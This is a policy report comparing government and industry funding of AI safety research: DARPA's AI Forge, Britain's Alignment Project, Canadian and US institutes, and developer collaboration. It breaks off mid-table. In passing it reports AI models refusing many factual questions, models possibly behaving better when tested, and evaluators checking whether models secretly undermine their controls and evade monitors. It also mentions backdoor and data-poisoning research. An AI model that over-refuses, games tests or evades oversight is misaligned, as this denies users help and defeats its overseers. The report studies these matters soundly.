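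*About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, describes the next steps. Universities first join the forum, a body of universities, companies and agencies. By late August 2026 it listed 129 institutions, including MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon but not Stanford, Princeton or Caltech. Many of the listed universities, such as Dakota State and Central Arkansas, rarely appear in accounts of frontier AI.

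Riverside Research then sends the members a solicitation. A team that wants to work on sandboxes, say, writes an abstract of up to five pages. It attaches an estimate of the money and computing it needs, a statement of the intellectual property it will use, the CVs of its key staff and a letter of endorsement from its university. The team may have only one principal investigator, who must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. It can have any number of co-investigators, including people from other universities.

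Riverside passes the abstracts to the programme's Governing Council, which invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day, preferably in person. The teams generally pay for their own travel. The Council chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each university. Each project runs for 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the Council.

Riverside therefore has much less say over the research than the Semiconductor Research Corporation's members or the Health Effects Institute's committees have over theirs. It relays messages, signs agreements and approves any outside partners a team wants to bring in. For a university, the main advantage is speed. DARPA asked in June whether each university could sign a subcontract with the government's standard conditions within 30 days of selection and, if not, which conditions, such as patent rights or limits on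 publication, usually caused delays.

The final step is less satisfactory. The Council that picked a project also watches its demonstration, and GovSignals describes no independent review like the Health Effects Institute's. A demonstration also suits a tool that works during it better than a careful finding that a popular method fails. Both are useful to a developer, but a project that produces such a finding can easily look unsuccessful.

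### Who sits on the Council

*Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Governing Council. These slides, made for a conference in August by the manager of AI Forge at DARPA, show DARPA as the Council's leader, the NSF as co-leader, and two advisory boards, one for the frontier AI companies and one for national security agencies. The companies appear to help identify problems and select projects, while the government provides the basic funding and approves the choices. The slides do not name any members or explain what happens when the boards disagree.

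Company advisers know much that DARPA's staff do not, such as which methods their engineers have tried and abandoned. They also have reason to prefer some results to others. A project that could reveal a weakness in one company's model might worry that company and please its rivals, but few on the board would support a project that could show all the companies' models to be unsafe. The government's approval gives some protection against this if officials can recognise a good project when the companies are unenthusiastic.

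The procedure also exposes researchers' ideas. DARPA told universities in June that company representatives might read their responses once the companies had joined the forum, and warned the universities not to include anything confidential. If the advisers read the abstracts too, an academic with an original idea will have to explain it to companies with far more engineers before receiving any money. A promise that advisers will not use or share unfunded proposals would help but would be hard to enforce.

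### What $1.5 million buys

In June DARPA expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more. For the first cycle, the forum capped each project at $1.5 million, including overheads. The money can pay for professors' time, postdoctoral researchers, students, travel and subcontractors.

The limit applies to the total, so every dollar of overhead leaves a dollar less for research. The table shows the effect of two overhead rates, assuming for simplicity that the university charges overhead on all its direct costs.

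| | 15% rate | 60% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs of research | $1,304,000 | $937,500 |
| Overheads | $196,000 | $562,500 |
| Total | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |

The difference in direct costs is about $367,000. If a postdoctoral researcher costs $125,000 a year, that is nearly three researchers.

In practice, the gap is usually smaller because universities do not charge overheads on everything. If $200,000 of the project's direct costs were tuition and other exempt items, the university with a 60% rate would have $1,012,500 for direct costs instead of $937,500. The limit still favours universities with low rates, since they can offer the Council a larger team for the same price. This is true whether their rates are low because they are efficient or because their buildings are cheaper.

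Computing does not count towards the limit. Each team estimates how much it needs and justifies the amount, and the forum has set no fixed maximum. This is sensible, because an experiment on a large model could otherwise use up a whole budget, and teams would choose problems that needed little computing. The first cycle uses cloud computing, so the university does not have to pay to power and cool the machines. A team that needs its own secure computing environment has to explain why.

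The size of the whole programme is less clear. In October 2026 the Defense Department announced an agreement to work with the NSF and listed "AI Forge ($40 million)" among their first joint interests. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reprints the announcement, which does not specify who will provide the money or over how many years. The $40 million would pay for 26 projects at the first cycle's funding limit if none of it went to Riverside's work. DARPA has said only that it expects to fund "several" projects a year.

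### Open licences and background IP

The programme is clearest about ownership. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work. In June, DARPA told universities not to respond if they could not accept shared intellectual property. A university can still own what it creates, but it cannot charge developers to use it.

GovSignals encourages teams to use the Apache 2.0 licence and lets them choose a similar one if the government agrees. Apache 2.0 expressly gives users a licence to the contributors' patents on their contributions, whereas the MIT licence, which DARPA had given as an example in June, does not mention patents. A university that released code under Apache 2.0 could not later demand royalties from a developer for using that code.

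Teams must also disclose any background IP they plan to use, even if they have already released it under an open licence. Suppose a team's new method for detecting backdoors works only with an older tool that its university has patented. The new method would be free, but a developer would still need a licence for the tool. Disclosure lets the Council notice the problem before it chooses the project, but the Council would still have to reject the project or persuade the university to license the tool as well.

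These terms suit safety research well and prevent most disputes between rivals, because no company can buy exclusive rights to a result. But companies that contribute nothing can also use the results. Members' main advantages seem to be influence over the projects, contact with the researchers and, judging by Marge's slides, early versions of the software.

### Publishable research with restrictions on people

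AI Forge pays only for fundamental research, so teams can normally publish their results. Universities have to protect ordinary contract information, but only at a basic level, far below the 110 requirements for controlled unclassified information. In June, DARPA asked them whether they could support controlled or classified research. The question placed no obligation on them, but it suggests that DARPA was at least interested in where follow-up work could go.

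Some of the problems will be hard to study in open research. DARPA wants tests that predict how an agent will perform on real missions, and Marge's slides include a promise of data relevant to military operations. Much of the most realistic data is likely to be secret or controlled, so researchers may have to use invented missions. Someone with a security clearance would then have to check whether the results hold for real ones.

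Openness also creates risks in research on adversarial robustness. To test a defence against backdoors, researchers generally have to build some, and an attacker can download the code as easily as a developer can. GovSignals mentions no procedure for briefly holding back such a result until a defence exists. A fixed delay, like the 60 days in Leonard Adleman's cryptography grant, would fill this gap, but the partners would have to word it carefully so that the work still counted as fundamental research.

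The restrictions on people are tighter. Only US citizens and permanent residents can be principal investigators or co-investigators, though other foreign researchers can take part, even as a project's technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit two identity documents and a form justifying their involvement. The government must approve each person before the pitch stage.

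This is a workable but awkward compromise for a programme with military sponsors. A foreign computer scientist could have the idea for a project, design the experiments and direct the daily work while a colleague with the required citizenship was formally its leader. The approval process could also discourage teams from including foreign students, since the forms take time and a refusal would leave the team a member short.

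The forum also excludes FFRDCs and UARCs, so Johns Hopkins and MIT can apply but the laboratories they run, the Applied Physics Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory, cannot. GovSignals gives no reason. Marge describes the universities as a source of new talent, and these laboratories already have long-term government work, so DARPA may want to reach other people. But the rule keeps out engineers who have spent years turning research into military systems. DARPA had seemed to value them in June, when it asked universities to list any agreements with UARCs that could help with large-scale computing.

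### What the companies contribute

Universities most need access to frontier models, but the public terms for it are vague. Marge's slides list computing power, company liaisons and credits for using frontier models among the resources for projects. They do not give amounts or specify which company will provide what.

Credits normally let a researcher send questions to a model on its developer's servers and read the answers. This is enough for the study of long-running failures, which deliberately avoids using the model's internals, but another of DARPA's problems is to discover the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions. A team could look for these in a model that anyone can download, but the findings might not hold for the closed models that the government might buy. The programme has not publicly promised access to the internals of those models. The companies could offer it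 privately, perhaps on their own premises, but a confidentiality clause could undo some of the openness that the programme's other terms protect.

To persuade companies to join, DARPA says that membership will strengthen their reputation in national security, bring them into line with American policy and help them shape how the government checks future AI systems. It also offers them the help of university researchers on problems that do not affect competition. The chance to shape the government's checks is probably the most valuable of these benefits, but it also most needs watching, because a company that helps design the test for its own product has an interest in how hard the test is.

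In late August 2026 GovSignals listed 13 government sponsors and no company sponsors. Eleven were defence or intelligence bodies, including the Army, the Navy and US Cyber Command, and the other two were the NSF and CAISI. GovSignals counted no active projects. A second page, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, said the first cycle had closed and the schedule for the next was still to come. Universities can revise and resubmit unsuccessful ideas, and the forum expects to issue a solicitation about every six months.

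In late October, DARPA's page for the programme named no winning teams or participating companies. Riverside may have signed subcontracts, and the eight companies from the workshop may be contributing, without any public announcement. But a university deciding whether to apply could not find out from these pages which models it would be able to study.

### One year, and one abstract from each university

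DARPA keeps the projects short because AI changes quickly. Marge contrasts the companies' rapid releases with government purchasing that takes several years, and offers six-month cycles as the remedy. A five-year plan written around today's models could be badly out of date by its second year. Short projects also let the Council stop funding a failing approach without cancelling a contract.

A year is long enough for some of the problems. A good team could build a set of tests for sandboxes in that time, or compare several methods of detecting poisoned data. But DARPA also says it wants foundational research, including a causal science of how models behave and sandboxes that researchers can prove secure. Neither is likely within 12 months. Doctoral students generally need support for several years, so a university that hires one for an AI Forge project has to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

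OSRD's wartime contracts were even shorter, but researchers could expect an extension if the work went well. GovSignals doesn't mention any such expectation for AI Forge. A successful team can apply again, but its next step would have to fit one of the current problems, which DARPA may have revised. The forum could let the Council renew a few projects for two or three years after their demonstrations and still keep most of the benefits of short projects.

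The limit of one abstract per university reduces the work of reviewing. If all 129 institutions apply, the Council will receive 129 abstracts, an average of fewer than nine for each problem. Without the limit, a few large computer science departments could send 129 by themselves. GovSignals gives no separate reason for the limit, but DARPA explained its similar limit on responses in June as a matter of "administrative clarity".

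The limit also prevents the concentration of money that Senator Harley Kilgore complained about during the Second World War. MIT and the University of Central Arkansas can each propose only one project per cycle, on one of the 15 problems.

The drawback is that universities do much of the selection themselves, where the Council cannot see it. At Carnegie Mellon, a dozen groups might have good ideas about AI control, and administrators would have to choose one of them, possibly over a better idea about interpretability. They may well prefer a famous professor to a young one with a more unusual proposal. If a university does not choose in advance and two of its groups submit abstracts, the forum evaluates the first one that meets the rules, which may not be the better one.

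Researchers can partly get around the limit, because joining another university's proposal does not count against their own university's limit. A second Carnegie Mellon team, for example, could join a project led by the University of Pittsburgh. This might lead to useful partnerships, but it also requires another subcontract, and Carnegie Mellon's share would come out of the same $1.5 million. A limit of one abstract in each research area would let large universities offer more of their best work and still keep the number of abstracts below 400.

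### Safety research for military users

DARPA justifies the national-security focus with an argument much like Kenneth Arrow's. Military systems may have to act faster than people can supervise them, in situations where mistakes are fatal. They must also work with old equipment and pass strict certification. DARPA expects companies to neglect research on these problems because it brings them little immediate profit.

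The argument is convincing for some of the 15 problems, such as building an agent that can move between secret and top-secret files, which few commercial customers need. But banks and hospitals also want agents that stay within their permissions and models that resist poisoned data, so developers already have reason to work on both. In those areas, AI Forge may pay for some research that companies would have done anyway. It could still be worth the money, because a university has to release its solution to everyone and a company might not.

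A military sponsor also has a large budget, can describe what it needs in detail and can buy systems that meet its standards. Developers that wanted its business would have a reason to adopt the research results, which a journal paper seldom gives them. The armed services were similarly demanding customers for wartime radar research.

But the focus also affects what counts as a solution. DARPA wants sandboxes that contain an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness", and ways to correct it without disrupting a fast-moving operation. A commercial developer would make similar demands, since customers avoid a product that keeps stopping. For the most dangerous uses, however, the right answer may be a control that slows the system down, or a finding that nobody should use it yet. Researchers are less likely to propose such work if they expect the Council to judge it by its effect on a mission.

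Some academics will also refuse to take part, as critics of military research at MIT did during the Vietnam War. Their objection is weaker here than it was then, because the research is open and most of it could also make civilian systems safer, though it is stronger for projects whose main use would be to help commanders trust autonomous weapons.

The larger gap is in questions that military agencies have little reason to ask, such as whether a developer tests its models honestly before releasing them and how a chatbot affects the people who confide in it. The open licences will allow civilian regulators and hospitals to use most of what AI Forge produces, but nothing in the published procedure lets them add a problem to the list.

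## Government safety institutes as research funders in Britain, Canada and the United States

Civilian agencies can fund AI safety research too, and some also test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests leading developers' new models, often before release. It looks for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

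### Testing models and paying for research

Testing models and funding research can help each other. Suppose AISI's testers suspect that a model recognises their tests and behaves better during them. They may have only a few weeks before the model's release, too little time to invent a better test. But they can describe the problem to a university team, pay the team to work on it and try the resulting method on the next model. AISI's *Grants* offered this prospect to applicants for an earlier scheme, the Challenge Fund, which paid up to £200,000 per project. A funder that never tested models would have to learn about such problems from others.

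AISI's combination of funding research and testing models also creates conflicts. No British law requires developers to give AISI early access to their models, so it depends on their goodwill, which could suffer if a grantee publishes a paper that embarrasses one of them. Academics who hope for another grant may also hesitate to criticise AISI's tests, which need outside criticism because the methods are new.

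The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar double role, but the Health Effects Institute acts as an intermediary between it and the researchers, whereas AISI has no intermediary between itself and its grantees.

### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project began with £15 million. In February 2026 the British government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million (about a fifth) from OpenAI.

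AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists the other contributors, including the Canadian and Australian safety institutes and two British public research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The other companies are Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Most of the rest are philanthropies and investment funds, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. AISI has not published a full breakdown of what each has given, and some of the support is computing time instead of cash.

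Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the first 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average grant was £450,000, and OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 grants of that size.

In February AISI said a second round would open that summer. By mid-August it thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason on the project's website. The delay is awkward for a fund meant to attract people from other fields, because a mathematician who has spent months learning about AI safety may go back to mathematics if there is nothing to apply for.

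### How AISI chose the first projects

Applicants first sent an outline, with no more than 500 words on the problem and their proposed solution. AISI researchers assigned as Research Sponsors judged the outlines on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 101 reached the next stage.

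Each of these applicants then worked with a Research Sponsor for about four weeks on a full proposal and budget. A panel assessed the proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI explains in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it kept the sponsors off the panel so that they would not argue for proposals they had helped to write.

This is a sensible precaution but comes late in the process. The sponsors judged the first stage and rejected about seven in eight applicants, while well over half of those shortlisted won a grant. AISI's staff therefore had more influence over the outcome than the use of an independent panel might suggest. Their view of which ideas are promising mattered most for unusual proposals, which are hard to defend in 500 words.

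The fund was much more open than AI Forge. Researchers of any nationality could apply from any country, subject to financial and legal checks, and a university could submit any number of different proposals. Companies could also apply, but instead of a grant they might receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business.

### Computing and expert help

The project offers cloud computing from AWS and other providers, and credits for querying commercial models. Teams that need dedicated machines for security reasons can request them. This support removes one of the main obstacles to academic work on large models, though, as with AI Forge, the credits do not give access to a model's internals. AISI advertises its "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, but does not promise grantees the same access in its call documents.

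Sponsors stay involved during a project, typically through monthly calls. An economist new to the field would benefit from talking regularly with people who have tested frontier models. But sponsors also help monitor progress, so a researcher who is stuck has to tell someone whose opinion may affect the next payment.

### Full economic costing

Since 2005 British universities have calculated the full economic cost of each project for the public research councils. They add up the direct costs, including a share of the salary of any professor who works on the project, and two charges for overheads, one for buildings and one for administration and central services. Both charges depend on how much researcher time the project uses, not on how much money it spends. The research councils normally pay 80% of the total, and the university covers the rest from other income, such as general government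 research funding or overseas students' fees.

A hypothetical one-year project needs a full-time postdoctoral researcher, who costs £55,000, and a tenth of a professor's time, which costs £12,000. Travel and software cost £15,000. If the university charges £60,000 a year per full-time researcher for buildings and administration, the overheads are 1.1 × £60,000, or £66,000. The full economic cost is therefore £148,000.

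The Alignment Project pays "100% of the eligible costs", but this may not be more generous than paying 80%, because the amount covered for overheads varies. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets applicants claim no overheads, claim a flat 20% of labour costs, or calculate their own figure, which AISI then judges appropriate or not. The 20% option needs no further documents, so AISI can process the grant faster.

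| Terms | Payment | Left for the university to find |
|---|---|---|
| Research council, 80% of full economic cost | £118,400 | £29,600 |
| Alignment Project, overheads at 20% of labour costs | £95,400 | £52,600 |
| Alignment Project, calculated overheads accepted in full | £148,000 | £0 |

The university that takes the quick option recovers only 64% of its full cost. A university that calculates its overheads could recover everything, but AISI only covers overheads that directly support the project. Full economic costing also includes a share of much broader services. A small non-profit with a rented office and no central administration, though, might find 20% plenty.

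American universities instead charge overheads as a percentage of spending. If the team added £50,000 of rented computing, an American university with a 60% rate would collect another £30,000 in overheads, while the British charge would not change because nobody has been hired. If the team instead added a second postdoctoral researcher at £55,000, overheads would rise by £33,000 at the American university and £60,000 at the British one. The British method is fairer for research that uses a lot of cloud computing, which costs a university little to administer. It is harder on projects that need many people, at least when the funder pays only part of the total.

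### The grant agreement

DSIT publishes a standard agreement for the grants it funds itself. AISI's *How to apply* says that this agreement is not negotiable and that other funders may use different terms.

Under the DSIT agreement, the university owns what it creates and keeps its background IP. The department gets a free, irrevocable, worldwide licence to use the results to support other projects. It can sublicense them, and the permitted uses include selling products. The licence is broader than the one the American government receives under the Bayh-Dole Act, which covers only work by or for the government. DSIT might be able to let a developer use a grantee's new test, depending on how lawyers interpret "supporting other projects".

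The agreement does not require the university to release its code, so a method could still be usable only by DSIT and its licensees. The agreement also defines the licensed material strangely widely, as everything the recipient produces during the funding period. Read literally, this could include unrelated work by the rest of the university. The drafters surely did not mean this, but a university that cannot negotiate the wording has to rely on that assumption.

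The agreement has no clause that lets the department review or delay a paper, and it treats publishing results as a proper use of the grant. Researchers may also give evidence to Parliament, but they cannot spend the grant on lobbying.

Two other clauses could still make a researcher cautious. Either side can end the agreement for any reason with 30 working days' notice, and DSIT will not pay the cost of dismissing staff. DSIT can also suspend payments or demand money back if an employee of the university "brings the Authority into disrepute". Such wording is common in government contracts and is probably meant to cover fraud and scandal. But a grantee who found that AISI's tests had missed something serious could be unsure whether saying so publicly would breach the clause. An explicit exception for research findings and academic criticism would remove that doubt.

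Grantees with other funders have less certainty about what they can publish. AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the funder and the project, and that venture capital investors might be more concerned about commercial secrets. A university should therefore find out who is funding a project before it promises a student a publishable thesis.

The timetable is a more everyday difficulty. AISI recommended four to six months for projects that it funded directly and six to 24 months for the rest. Four to six months would barely give a university time to advertise and fill a job, though AISI let applicants add time for recruitment. DSIT can also reclaim money left unspent when the government's financial year ends in March. It pays universities monthly for money they have already spent. AISI introduced monthly payments in response to feedback, so that grantees would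 not have to wait until the end of a project to be paid.

### The first projects

The 60 projects draw on computer science, mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Their two shared aims, set out in AISI's *Our priority research areas*, are to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that do not try to.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes explanations and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks the sources of information from the web to help it distinguish facts from opinions. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, because a system with no aims of its own has less reason to deceive anyone.

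Bengio has also endorsed the Alignment Project on its website. The field is so small that the obvious advisers are often strong applicants too. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on the rules and incentives that surround AI systems. Among other things, they ask what a system should remember. A person negotiating with a supplier cannot choose to forget last year's prices, but an engineer can make an AI agent forget them. This gives the designer a way to shape behaviour that has no close equivalent in ordinary economics.

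Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both of Stanford, study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. An optimiser searches through many possible models for one that does well, and researchers cannot easily predict which one it will find. Two models may perform equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. Silverstein and a colleague previously developed an optimiser whose search follows a known probability distribution, so that researchers could calculate how likely it is to end up in a given region of the possible models. The team will test whether this works on larger models and whether it can steer training towards the safer of two solutions.

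These projects are more speculative than most of what a company or a military agency would pay for, and some will probably fail. Supporting speculative work is a point in the fund's favour, since companies have the least reason to fund it themselves. The results will also take time. A two-year project announced in February 2026 will not finish until 2028, and AISI has so far announced awards and plans but no findings. The large number of applications shows that many researchers want the money, but it is little guide to whether they will produce useful methods.

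### What companies gain by contributing

OpenAI and Anthropic contribute to the Alignment Project, a fund led by the institute that tests their models. The fund pays for research on methods that any developer might use, such as a project on optimisers, rather than assessments of products like ChatGPT. The arrangement would be much more troubling if the companies' money paid for the tests themselves.

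Contributors can still influence the research. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder score full applications by its own criteria. A company could use this to support projects that suit its own research programme and leave the others to compete for public money. OpenAI said its contribution would not affect the choice of projects, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. If so, its money lets AISI fund more of the teams it has already approved. AISI could make this easy to check by publishing which funder paid for each project and whether that funder had scored it.

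A company can also benefit without choosing anything, because it gets to know promising researchers and can tell legislators that it supports independent safety research. For OpenAI, £5.6 million is a small price for these benefits. The British government also has an interest in good news, and presented the new contributions as a way of encouraging public confidence in AI. A fund with these backers may find it easier to support research on making powerful systems safe than research on whether companies should build them at all.

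Governments and philanthropies fund the project alongside the companies, which offers some protection against a single developer closing it by withdrawing. That protection depends on how much each funder gives, and only OpenAI's figure stands out in the public announcements.

### Canada's division of labour

Canada's government is less directly involved with its grantees. It launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, works on problems the government has chosen. CIFAR, a research charity that already ran Canada's programme of university chairs in AI, manages a separate programme in which academics propose their own projects. This programme gives small grants for new ideas and larger ones to teams from several disciplines that build practical tools.

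An academic in CIFAR's programme therefore deals with a research organisation rather than with the officials who advise ministers on AI. CIFAR also has experience of judging research and a network of academics to help. The government still provides the money and could cut it, so the arrangement protects individual decisions better than the whole programme.

This distance gives government specialists less contact with the academics, who may be slower to learn of problems that turn up in practice. Britain's sponsors do offer that contact. Combining the two approaches would let the testers suggest problems and advise the teams while an outside body chose the projects and held the contracts. The Canadian institute and CIFAR both belong to the Alignment Project, so they have first-hand experience of the British method.

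### The American centre and its three names

The US AI Safety Institute began at the same time as its British equivalent but has faced much greater difficulties. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was to test models and write voluntary safety guidelines for companies.

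In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has the same abbreviation as the Canadian institute. He told it to concentrate on threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to resist foreign rules that might burden American companies. Testing for dangerous abilities remained part of its work.

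By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The term spread quickly through the government, and even a NIST web page from 2017 is now titled *Super intelligence*. The new name does not mean that the centre works only on machines more capable than people.

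According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

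This budget is too small to make the centre a major research funder. The centre helps to run AI Forge, but its whole annual budget would pay for only six projects at that programme's limit of $1.5 million each. The halt in publishing may matter more to universities, because academics cannot check or improve a test they cannot read about.

### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press also reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science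 advisers.

Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's work. An administration that wants to help American AI companies might soften or bury a finding that one of their models could help someone make a biological weapon. An informal arrangement makes such interference harder to detect, since outsiders may never learn what the White House asked for. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, sees a wider attempt to treat model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for secrecy and leaves less room for privacy and civil rights.

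Other people think the move could help. A centre with $10 million and no permanent director has little influence in Washington, and officials close to the president might get it more money and make other agencies listen. Vannevar Bush had similar access to Roosevelt, but he was developing weapons that the government wanted to use. Unlike Bush, a testing centre has to persuade the public that its results are impartial, especially when it examines companies that the president wants to succeed.

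The new arrangement cannot explain all of the centre's troubles, because its directors had left and it had stopped publishing reports before anyone described it as answering to the White House. The critics may still be right about the danger even if they are wrong about the cause. If the supporters are right, the centre should soon have a permanent director, a larger budget and new public reports, none of which it had in early November.

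## What rival AI developers share now, and what competition law allows

The American centre has a small budget and has stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders in the United States depend heavily on what the AI developers arrange. The developers have tested one another's models, agreed to exchange warnings and paid into a common research fund. They have done much less joint research than chip makers did at SEMATECH, and Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify how much more the law would allow.

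### Two companies test each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models in simulated situations, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. Nearly all the models from both companies agreed too readily with the user. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes.

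The last result shows why a rival's test is useful. Suppose one model refuses 70 questions out of 100 and gets 5 wrong, while another refuses 10 and gets 30 wrong. A doctor might prefer the first and a novelist the second. A company that tests only its own models can unknowingly design a test that rewards the behaviour it already prefers.

The main limit, as Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is that the companies tested only models they had already released, so the exercise could not reveal problems in a model before the public got it. Each company also knew its own models better than its rival's, so the comparisons were not quite fair. Still, the two companies ran the exercise without an intermediary or an exemption from competition law.

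### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement for members to voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. For example, a company that finds a way to get past its model's safeguards can warn the others, whose models may well have the same weakness.

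Felstead found very few public details about how the Forum's members exchange warnings. Outsiders cannot tell how many warnings they have exchanged or whether anybody acted on them, whereas the CERT Coordination Center eventually published the software flaws it passed between vendors.

The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers to study the risks of frontier models. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. That sum is useful to academics but very small for these companies. OpenAI alone later promised £5.6 million to Britain's Alignment Project.

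### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down until safety research could catch up. His first proposal was to embed independent evaluators in each company and give them access much like an employee's. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that he compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic promised to embed evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

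In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot projects with four organisations. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and Transluce will spend six weeks on site examining those tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

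This is a form of structured access, in which outsiders study a model under set conditions without receiving a copy of it. More commonly, researchers get only credits for querying the model. The four claims Apollo plans to assess show how much more researchers can do with deeper access.

- **Demanding tests do not provoke the model into undermining its controls.** A researcher can check much of this by questioning the model.
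- **Training did not reward such behaviour.** This requires training data and copies of the model saved at different stages of training.
- **The model has not tried it during use inside the company.** Only the company's internal records can show this.
- **Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.** The researcher needs to see both the reasoning and the monitoring system.

Apollo's team of six will have four months and access to material for all four claims, but OpenAI has kept considerable control. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), the access covers only the models, periods and questions that both sides have agreed on. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview.

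Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for interviews is stricter. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had ignored a warning, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

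The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the project but argues that it falls well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He is right about the promise, because an employee would not need to have every question agreed in advance. But the evaluators will see far more than an academic with credits does, and Apollo's right to explain what OpenAI removed is valuable. The work is still mainly an inspection of one company, and Anthropic and Google will learn only what the evaluators publish.

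### The White House accord and a planned standards body

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes the accord's four voluntary commitments. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, set up a team to oversee this, have an outside party assess it, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the results.

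The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. They are to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by the end of 2026, and aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

None of the four commitments requires joint research. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the Center for AI Safety suggests this could be the most important part of the accord if it protects them from competition law. That protection seems doubtful, because a voluntary accord does not change the law. An administration can decide not to sue the companies for meeting, but customers or competitors can still bring their own cases.

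Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are modelling it on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

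In November seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, signed a text in Paris that supports independent testing. Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

### What a rival could gain

Developers could share much more than this, but they would lose far more by sharing some kinds of material than others. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from least to most valuable to a competitor. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

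| Material | What a rival could gain | A reasonable way to share it |
|---|---|---|
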